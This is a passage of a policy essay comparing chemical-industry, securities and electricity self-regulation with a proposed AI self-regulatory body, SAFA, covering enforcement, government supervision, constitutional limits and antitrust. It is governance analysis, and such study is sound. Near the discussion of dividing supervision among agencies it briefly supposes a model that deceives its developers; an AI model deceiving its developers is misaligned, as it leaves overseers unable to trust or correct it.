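The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for an ongoing reduction in waste without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Its policy was to revoke the membership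 of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

The association did apply some pressure. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board. Board members and staff then contacted those companies. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, which spared them further embarrassment and freed them from the codes.

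### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type.

Companies that belonged to the program in 1990 were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and afterward they improved more slowly. The second result is less certain, because when King and Lenox compared each company's record before and after joining, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But few companies joined or left, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made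 them look dirtier than they were.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program, though meant to improve its members, may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

A bigger difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If those struggling with pollution are the most likely to do so, members will look bad even when the program helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of the chemical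 company Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. The effect of membership can then be measured at the Louisiana plant.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of normal progress. The method would fail if a company such as Dow applied what it learned at a New Jersey plant to one in Louisiana, but that would make members look cleaner, so it is unlikely to explain the result. The exact size of the increase is less reliable, because the draft, which used fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor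 the final paper found that the program made the average member's plant cleaner.

Joining could make a company less careful because membership works like insurance. After a spill, a member can tell a court or a newspaper that it followed the industry's accepted practices. If outsiders cannot see how well it followed them, membership protects it even if it spends nothing on reducing pollution.

### Who joins when nobody is expelled

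Suppose membership brings a company goodwill worth 10 a year. Following the rules costs a clean company 3 and a dirty one 15. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the rules and gains 10. If the association reliably expels cheats, the dirty company would lose 5 by joining and complying, so it stays out, while the clean company still gains 7 by joining.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 American companies and four trade association programs in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. This pattern fits the theory, but with only four programs, something else about them could explain the difference.

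In the example, however, expelling the dirty company makes the membership list more trustworthy without making the company cleaner. That is enough for customers who want to avoid dirty companies, but it does little for people living downstream unless exclusion hurts the company enough that it decides to comply.

Chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, had a stricter association. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to submit their environmental policies for review, and it later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site audit. These refusals were much easier to prove than poor performance would have been. The association would not name the twelve companies, so the public did not learn which ones to avoid.

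Nash thinks the distributors accepted this discipline because they needed the manufacturers' business. Responsible Care required manufacturers to review their distributors, and several manufacturers had stopped using those that fell short. So the manufacturers were more willing to police the companies they did business with than one another.

### Why accidents fell

The same program seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Members had about 1.6 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.1 at other plants, but this may be because companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

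To separate the program's effect from the choice to join, the study used federal air pollution rules. Companies that had to cut certain pollutants anyway gave up less by joining, and those cuts were unlikely to affect accidents. By this estimate, the program reduced accidents at member plants by 69%, from about 4.3 per 100 plants to about 1.3. Matching member plants to similar non-member plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The data included only 304 accidents, and the main result just passed a lenient statistical test. The program probably reduced accidents, but the 69% estimate is not reliable.

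Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by how each affects the company. An explosion injures the company's own workers, destroys its equipment and raises its insurance bill. Managers can often make explosions less likely just by paying attention, and Responsible Care got them to do so through the report that chief executives had to sign and regional meetings where they faced their peers. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal and harmed people outside the company.

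### What outside certification added

Responsible Care introduced visits by industry peers in the 1990s, but the visitors checked whether a company had a plan, not whether the plan worked. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the program required members to make public. Only 58% responded, and about one in six of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

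From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor and to renew the certification every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, compared members and non-members before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. They got the same result with 1,136 plants in the published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They also found no clear benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010, so the early safety gains may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

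By contrast, members cut pollution more than non-members did once certification began, according to a 2013 draft study cited by Li and colleagues. The draft became *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019).

| | Before outside certification | After outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Members did no better, and probably worse | Members improved more than non-members |
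| Accidents | Members probably had fewer | No clear further effect |

The findings are compatible because peer pressure was enough when a company would benefit from better behavior anyway, and outside checks helped when it would not. The top right cell has the least evidence, and nobody has tested whether certification would have worked without the possibility of losing membership.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities are under third-party audit and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without a comparison to non-members, the 6% fall is not evidence that the program works.

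For AI, this suggests putting outside checks where developers have the least reason of their own to be careful, such as on risks to people who are not their customers.

### FINRA's power to fine and expel

FINRA has the strong enforcement powers that Responsible Care lacked. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. In 2018, FINRA expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from the industry. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty up to then. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about half a day, so an AI body would need much larger fines or a different kind of penalty.

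FINRA usually has members correct problems rather than punishing them. FINRA (2026) reported that its staff review about 70,000 of members' advertisements and other communications each year and send up to 9,000 notices asking for changes. It is also moving some lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, and settling more problems informally. These changes could free staff to pursue the worst offenders, or they could be the start of weaker enforcement. The number of serious cases over the next few years will be better evidence of which is happening than the number of notices.

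A good deal of misconduct persists even under the threat of expulsion and lifetime bans. Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new jobs in the industry within a year, so about 72 of every 100 offenders were still advising customers a year later. Those who changed firms tended to join ones that already employed more people with misconduct records.

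Many of the cases were customer complaints that ended in a settlement, and a ban would have been too harsh for some of them, so this is not simply a failure by FINRA. But it shows how a penalty loses force when another employer will ignore it. If one AI lab dismissed a manager for hiding test results, a less careful lab could hire the same person a month later.

Customers can look up a broker's history in FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, but brokers can ask arbitrators to remove complaints from it. Honigsberg and Jacob, in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), found that brokers who had complaints removed were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the erased complaints would have been a useful warning. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, and erasing a complaint now generally requires a unanimous decision by three specially trained arbitrators.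 An AI body should correct false findings but keep true ones on the record, even after the company has fixed the problem.

### Whether AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have so far made promises much like those in Responsible Care. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored each company on its public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

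The companies scored worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This is surprising because theft would hurt the developer itself. The most likely explanation is that companies avoid describing their defenses in public. A company could therefore score badly despite having good security, or score well by publishing a policy that nobody follows.

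At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twenty eventually signed, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in the spring of 2025. Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52%, which means companies could have made up much of the shortfall without any new ideas.

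Companies that break a promise have faced little beyond bad publicity. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right or impose a penalty.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose guidance is optional, has apparently never penalized a member. SAFA's enforcement powers are still unspecified. If SAFA turns out to have none, the chemical industry's experience suggests that developers with the most to hide would benefit most from using its name.

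### Publicity

The easiest penalty to impose is publishing what a company did. King and Lenox's research is a good example. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to Lenox's findings by pointing to its new management system and a security program with outside verification.

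That research depended on a public database to which companies had to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries, and the United States has no equivalent public database for frontier AI. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules could provide one if SAFA published the reports.

A body run by competitors could also choose whose failures to publish. It might announce a rival's security flaw the day it learns of it, but give its founding members three months to fix theirs. Fixed deadlines for every company, with a right to reply, would prevent most of this. The body would have to punish hiding an incident more severely than having one, because otherwise companies that report their incidents would have worse records than companies that hide them.

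### Procurement and insurance

Large customers can refuse to buy from companies that break the rules. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification to an international environmental standard. The chemical industry's association tried to convince them that its own program, Responsible Care, was just as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. A government that buys AI could be equally demanding. It can also enforce rules better than most private customers because it has a reason to care about people who never use the product.

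Lenox suggests that governments could favor members of a self-regulatory program when awarding contracts, provided the program works. But if only members can win a contract, a small developer might pass every test and still lose the sale because it could not afford SAFA's dues or because SAFA would not admit it. Buyers can avoid this by asking for evidence that a model meets the standard and accepting it from any competent auditor.

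Insurers can charge a careless company higher premiums, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer has done. But higher premiums, like testing costs, hurt a startup far more than a large company, which could also go without insurance. The penalty is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models. It could also hurt a careful newcomer if insurers accepted reports only from auditors its rivals had approved.

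### Cloud access

Chemical companies buy many of their ingredients from one another. Lenox mentions a suggestion that members of a program could charge non-members more for them. This would be a powerful way to stop free riding, but it would also invite collusion. The equivalent in AI is computing power. A developer without its own data centers could not train or run a large model for long if the cloud companies refused to serve it.

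The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, build their own AI models and have invested in other developers. If SAFA asked Google's cloud business to cut off a startup, Google could lose both a customer and a competitor. If Google itself broke the rules, it could keep using its own data centers. Cutting off a developer also does not affect copies of its open-weight models that others have already downloaded.

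Cutting off a developer's cloud access is therefore a bad penalty for missing a deadline or failing an ordinary audit. It makes more sense as an emergency measure against a particular model, ordered by someone with no stake in the market. The order should expire unless that person renews it, and it should leave the developer's other products running so that customers who never used the model do not lose service.

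### Expulsion

Expelling a member can hurt a voluntary body more than it hurts the member. The member keeps its product, saves its dues and no longer has to let inspectors in. The body loses income and influence, especially if the member is large. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that 21 state legislators called on the chemical association to expel three companies for unethical behavior. The three were the world's main makers of brominated flame retardants, the kind of members a trade association least wants to lose. SAFA would face the same problem in expelling Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, because each is a large part of the industry it wants to govern.

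If the law made membership a condition of releasing a model, expulsion would be so severe that the body might hesitate to use it against a large company, and a mistaken expulsion could destroy a small one. The Cato Institute essay recommends milder penalties for minor faults, such as a provisional certificate with a deadline for fixing them. It would have a federal agency make any decision that shuts a company out of the market, or put such decisions on hold pending prompt review by an independent agency.

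SAFA could borrow a simpler rule from the chemical distributors without waiting for a law. A member that refused an inspection would automatically lose its membership, and SAFA would publish the member's name. The member's rivals would only have to decide whether it had let the inspectors in.

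## Government supervision of a private regulator

Government supervision might make an industry body more willing to punish its largest members, but it doesn't guarantee enforcement. In the early 1990s, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, policed American securities dealers under SEC supervision. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers followed a custom that raised investors' costs. The NASD knew about the custom for years and did nothing to stop it.

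### Quarters and eighths

Most share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. A Nasdaq dealer posted two prices for a stock, a bid at which it would buy and a higher ask at which it would sell, and profited from the difference, called the spread. Most small customers traded at the best bid or best ask posted by any dealer. If the best bid was $20.50 and the best ask was $20.75, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. An ask of $20.625, an odd eighth, would have halved the loss.

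Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. If every dealer in a stock avoids odd eighths, the gap between the best bid and ask cannot fall below 25 cents. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the pattern.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). The publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on May 24 an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads. Whatever the cause, the drop was so sudden that the earlier spreads probably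 had little to do with the dealers' costs.

At least part of the pattern may have a more innocent explanation. Paul Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes it to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer has posted the best price. A dealer who offers a better price then wins few new customers and earns less from existing ones. The SEC described much the same incentive in its 1996 report on the NASD, but its staff had also listened to thousands of hours of traders' taped telephone calls. Dealers who broke the custom got harassing calls from competitors, some of whom refused to trade with them. Such a dealer might be told, "You're spoiling it for everybody," according to the Justice Department (1996).

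The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system where their quotes did not change the price the public paid. That is hard to explain without some understanding among them. Investigators found no evidence that all the dealers had met secretly and agreed to avoid odd eighths, but the custom could exist without such a meeting.

### What the NASD knew

In June 1990, members of the NASD's trading committee discussed the custom in front of the organization's lawyers and market surveillance staff. One member called it an "ethic," and two others mentioned the telephone calls. The committee decided that a traders' association should deal with it. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the peer pressure in a memo to management and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but the NASD still did not investigate.

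After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the charge and sponsored research to discredit it. The NASD had a contract with one outside economist that allowed it to block publication by paying $1,000, though the contract may not have been for this research.

The SEC traced much of the failure to the dealers' power inside the NASD. Staff could not bring a disciplinary case until a committee of members approved it, and members also judged the cases and decided whom to admit. In New York, a committee made up mostly of dealers delayed applications from firms likely to use an automatic system for small orders. Dealers disliked the system because it made them trade at the prices they had posted. The NASD also subjected some of these applicants to conditions that its own rules did not allow.

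In 1994, firms that used the system filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honor their posted prices. An NASD committee dismissed most of the complaints under criteria that conflicted with the rule it was supposed to enforce.

Even a rule meant to narrow spreads may have made matters worse. It limited each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. If every dealer had a spread of 75 cents and two of them cut theirs to 50, the limit fell to about 73 cents, and everyone else had to narrow theirs too. The rule therefore gave dealers a strong reason to stop one another from cutting.

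The SEC already had considerable power over the NASD, and it had temporarily approved a rule change that restricted the small-order system. In 1963, a study by its staff had found that dealers in this market failed to honor their quotes and that committees of members set wide spreads. Yet two professors using a set of price quotes later did more to expose the custom than the SEC had. In its 1996 report, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

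### Settlements and reforms

The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 and settled the same day. The firms agreed to stop following the custom, to record a sample of their traders' calls, and to let government lawyers listen in unannounced. The department had no authority to seek damages. A judge approved the deal over objections from investors' lawyers, who could not use the new tapes as evidence, according to Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Case Against Brokers*. Investors brought their own lawsuit, and 37 firms agreed to pay $1.03 billion to settle it while denying wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd*.

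The SEC censured the NASD, and the NASD committed $100 million over five years to improving surveillance and enforcement. The NASD put its regulatory staff and the Nasdaq market in separate subsidiaries and gave the public more seats on its boards. It also agreed to end members' veto over disciplinary cases and to apply the same admission criteria to every applicant.

In January 1997, new SEC rules began to let customers' orders compete directly with dealers' quotes, and Nasdaq began displaying the better prices that dealers had been offering on private systems. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell dramatically without harming market quality. Outside competition made it harder for dealers to keep up their scheme, while a more independent board could help catch future ones.

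### Lax enforcement and the threat of investigation

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses a model of fraud to show how members of an SRO can gain from weak enforcement without agreeing on a price.

Suppose an adviser invests a customer's money, and only the adviser can see whether the investment returns $100 or $60. If it returns $100, a dishonest adviser can report $60 and keep the other $40. The customer can discourage this by promising a bonus for reporting $100. If nobody investigates, the bonus has to be $40. If someone investigates half of all $60 reports and takes back any stolen money, cheating gains the adviser only $20 on average, so a $20 bonus is enough. If only one in ten of those reports is investigated, the bonus has to be $36.

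Advisers therefore prefer few investigations, and an SRO that serves them will investigate less than customers would like. Competition does not remove the bonus, because a customer cannot trust an adviser who offers to work for less. The SRO does not want to cut investigations too far, since customers who have to pay very large bonuses will put their money elsewhere.

Now suppose a government agency can also investigate, at a higher cost that customers bear, and wants half the reports checked. If the SRO checks 10%, the agency will check another 40%. The advisers lose their large bonuses anyway, and the added cost drives away some customers. The SRO does better by checking half the reports itself, so the agency never has to investigate.

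The NASD's record looks similar. In 1993 it brought no formal cases against its larger members for refusing to honor quotes, and in 1994 it brought two. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13.

The threat works only if the agency can see what the SRO is doing. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) predicts that if the SRO can announce strict enforcement and then carry out less, and the agency finds out too late to respond, the SRO will leave all the investigating to the agency. Laboratory experiments supported this prediction. Van Koten proposes fairly light supervision, in which the agency checks that the SRO did what it announced and penalizes it if it did not. An agency supervising an AI body would count the body's inspections and read a sample of its files.

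Threats can also backfire. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. A company that promises to police itself only to avoid a penalty may do no more than is needed to avoid it. This fits the DeMarzo model, which also predicts just enough enforcement to keep the government away.

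Customers may also become less vigilant once an SRO exists. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that an SRO's investigations can replace the penalties customers would otherwise impose by leaving, and can leave customers worse off. A company that would have dropped an AI developer after an alarming incident might wait for SAFA's verdict instead.

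### The powers of a supervisor

FINRA is one model for supervision, and the electricity industry has another. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to prevent blackouts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. NERC's standards were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress made them enforceable two years later.

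| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Approving rules | Approves major rules in advance, and can suspend minor ones within 60 days | Approves every standard before it becomes mandatory |
| Changing rules | Can rewrite them | Can send them back, but not rewrite them |
| Filling a gap | Can add a rule itself | Can order NERC to propose one |
| Budget | No yearly approval, though changes to fees go through the rule process | Approves it every year |
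| Appeals | Hears them before a federal court does | Hears them before a federal court does |
| Direct enforcement | Yes | Yes |

FINRA's two-speed system for rule changes would suit AI well. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that updates to tests take effect immediately, while larger changes go through public comment and agency approval within months. Deciding which changes are minor would be difficult. Replacing one biology test with another may seem minor, but it could take a competitor's model off the market.

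FERC's power to order a standard can work quickly. In April 2013, gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC ninety days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline. But Thomas points out that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate, so the plan would let an AI supervisor write the missing rule itself.

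A supervisor that approves an SRO's budget can stop it from underfunding its own inspectors. A hostile supervisor could use the same power to cut the inspectors' funding, so Thomas proposes that Congress set a minimum and a maximum for the SRO's income as a share of spending on computing power.

A company that loses a case before a self-regulatory body needs somewhere to appeal, but two levels of appeal may protect it less than they seem to. Emily Hammond's *Double Deference in Administrative Law* examines how an agency may defer to the body's expertise and a court may then defer to the agency's. When both defer, nobody outside the industry has looked closely at the original decision. This matters more in AI than in most fields because few judges or officials could evaluate a disputed safety test themselves.

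Direct enforcement lets the supervisor bring cases that the SRO will not. Thomas expects the SRO to do most of the inspecting and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the supervisor handles large fines and orders to suspend a model. The supervisor could also sanction the SRO itself for neglecting its duties, as the SEC did with the NASD.

Thomas also expects members to want rules enforced against one another, since each rule burdens some developers more than others. The Nasdaq case makes this less reassuring, because the dealers all profited from the same custom and the NASD directed much of its enforcement at firms the dealers disliked. An AI body with perhaps a dozen members could easily overlook a practice that benefits all of them.

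### Supervised AI plans and SAFA

Thomas, Google and Hassabis all want federal supervision of the private regulator. Google's June 2026 policy paper adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO." Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. Google wants countries eventually to test their own companies' models and accept each other's approvals.

Thomas's design gives the most detail on what happens when a company breaks a rule or disputes a decision. Supporters of the other plans mostly agreed that a body should set standards but did not explain who would check compliance.

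The proposals also differ over who should supervise. Bessent's plan would reportedly give the job to the SEC, which knows how to oversee an SRO but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In April, Thomas wanted a new agency, partly to avoid changing the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. By July, Thomas preferred to build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff, who already had much of the expertise, whereas a new agency could take years to set up.

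SAFA would start without a government supervisor, so no agency could change its rules, hear an appeal from a company SAFA had treated unfairly, or order it to investigate a founder. The threat of legislation would remain, but van Koten's condition would hold only if SAFA let officials see how it enforced its standards.

Starting with voluntary membership is still a reasonable choice when Congress has not acted. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, notes that Congress did not generally require securities dealers to join an SRO until 1983. The comparison is slightly too favorable to SAFA, because the SEC directly regulated dealers who stayed out, and no federal regulator does the same for AI developers that stay out of SAFA.

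Thomas describes a middle course that needs no new law. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would address some of the antitrust risk. The new body would send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. SAFA could do part of this on its own by submitting its standards to CAISI and opening its inspection records to the center's staff. CAISI could report its findings to Congress but could not order changes.

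### Constitutional limits

A compulsory body, unlike SAFA, would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, Congress generally cannot give a private group power over unwilling companies without government supervision. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final say.

The main recent test involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel through an expedited procedure. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An expelled firm might be out of business by the time it won its appeal. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

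In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the regulator's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected to the private body's enforcement powers, although other appeals courts had upheld the arrangement. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration in 2025. If courts do require the supervising agency to have the power to rewrite rules, giving it the SEC's powers would be safer than giving it FERC's.

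The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, has a more sweeping objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint officials who exercise significant executive power, though Congress can allow simpler procedures for junior ones. FINRA examines firms and enforces federal law, but none of its officials are appointed this way. On this view, letting the SEC review FINRA's decisions does not solve the problem.

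Hoefer would have the private body test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while federal officials made the binding decisions. That might satisfy the nondelegation doctrine but probably not Morgan, whose objection extends to a private body conducting examinations and writing regulations. But a court that accepted Morgan's argument in full would have to undo much of American securities regulation, so a narrower ruling seems more likely.

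The objection does expose a tension in Thomas's plan. Thomas wants only the SRO's board to have the power to remove board members, to protect them from a president who dislikes their decisions. But Morgan thinks the Constitution forbids people to regulate without answering to the president. The more independent the board is, the more a court may want a government official to control what it does.

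The Cato Institute essay argues that close supervision makes a private regulator more accountable but also brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door," and hoped never to use it. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and self-regulation gradually became, in the essay's words, "federal administration by another name." Peirce similarly concludes in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA no longer answers to the industry as a true self-regulatory organization would, but also lacks a government agency's accountability to the public.

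Cato would attach each of its specialized evaluators to an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity evaluator would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, for example, and a biological one to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards. Dividing supervision this way would put less power in any one body, and the supervisors would understand the work. But a general-purpose model would need to satisfy several of these bodies, and a developer might try to steer a borderline risk toward the most lenient. No agency would be clearly responsible for risks that fit none of them, such as a model that deceives its developers.

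The Nasdaq case also fits poorly with the Cato history. When Christie and Schultz published, the SEC had held its expanded powers for almost twenty years, but its supervision had not kept up with them, and the dealers' committees were still running the NASD much as they liked.

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory create an ordinary agency with an SRO's advantages, including industry funding and faster rule-making. In practice, Congress does not let civil servants earn the $1 million a year that Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost. This pay limit is a good argument for private testers but a weaker one for private enforcement, since someone has to decide whether to punish a company even if the testers work elsewhere.

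### When the supervisor is the problem

A supervisor can fall under the influence of the industry just as an SRO can. The supervisor depends on the SRO for much of its information, and its staff may hope to work for the companies later. Thomas warns that the Commerce Department, where the plan would put the supervisor, leans toward industry.

Government supervision can also serve a president's political interests. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any supervisor will now be subject to political control, so formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another. A White House that wanted to favor one developer could have the supervisor reject a rule that hurt that developer, or demand a rule that hurt a critic.

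The government can do some of this without an SRO. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A formal process could be better if it forced officials to state their reasons, but it would also give them more ways to intervene.

Thomas would limit the supervisor in turn, letting it edit rules only on subjects that Congress had assigned to the SRO. The supervisor would have to take public comment before requesting a rule and give reasons for its decisions, which the SRO could challenge in court. Hoefer would end any compulsory system after five years unless Congress renewed it. That would force lawmakers to look at the results, but it would also give the companies a deadline for lobbying for weaker rules.

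Secrecy would make political misuse harder to detect. A test that shows how to carry out a new kind of cyberattack may be valuable to an intelligence agency, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the body could turn into a branch of the intelligence services without their legal protections. They propose deciding in advance which results become public ratings, which go only to the developer, and which the government may classify. Under their proposal, a small group of intelligence officials with clearances could suggest threats to test for but would not write the tests.

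Public ratings would also give outsiders data to check. Christie and Schultz could work from dealers' quotes without the NASD's permission or a security clearance. An AI body could publish how many models it tested, how many failed, how long each developer waited and how often the supervisor changed the result. If one company always waited ten days and its rivals thirty, a researcher could ask why, regardless of whether any favoritism came from the industry or the White House.

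## Antitrust law and agreements made for safety

SAFA would start without a federal supervisor, so antitrust law would be the main legal limit on what its members could agree to do. Antitrust law also applies to the regular meetings that six companies promised at the White House in September 2026. Some AI executives think the law hinders useful safety work and want the federal government to relax it, while critics reply that most of this work is already legal.

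### How courts judge an agreement

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that bans agreements "in restraint of trade." A court first has to decide whether competitors agreed on anything. A developer that postpones a model on its own has not broken Section 1, even if it hopes others will do the same. If it offers to wait as long as a rival waits, and the rival accepts, they probably have an agreement, even if it is unwritten. Similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement, because two companies may postpone their models for the same good reason.

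A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason," usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have done as much good. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* recommends recognizing four steps, the last of which would normally be weighing the remaining harm against the benefit.

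Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, and a federal administration friendly to the defendants cannot stop them.

### The engineers who would not bid

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before discussing the fee. If the two could not agree on a fee, the client could try another engineer, but could not compare several prices at once. The society argued that bidding would endanger the public by tempting engineers to cut corners.

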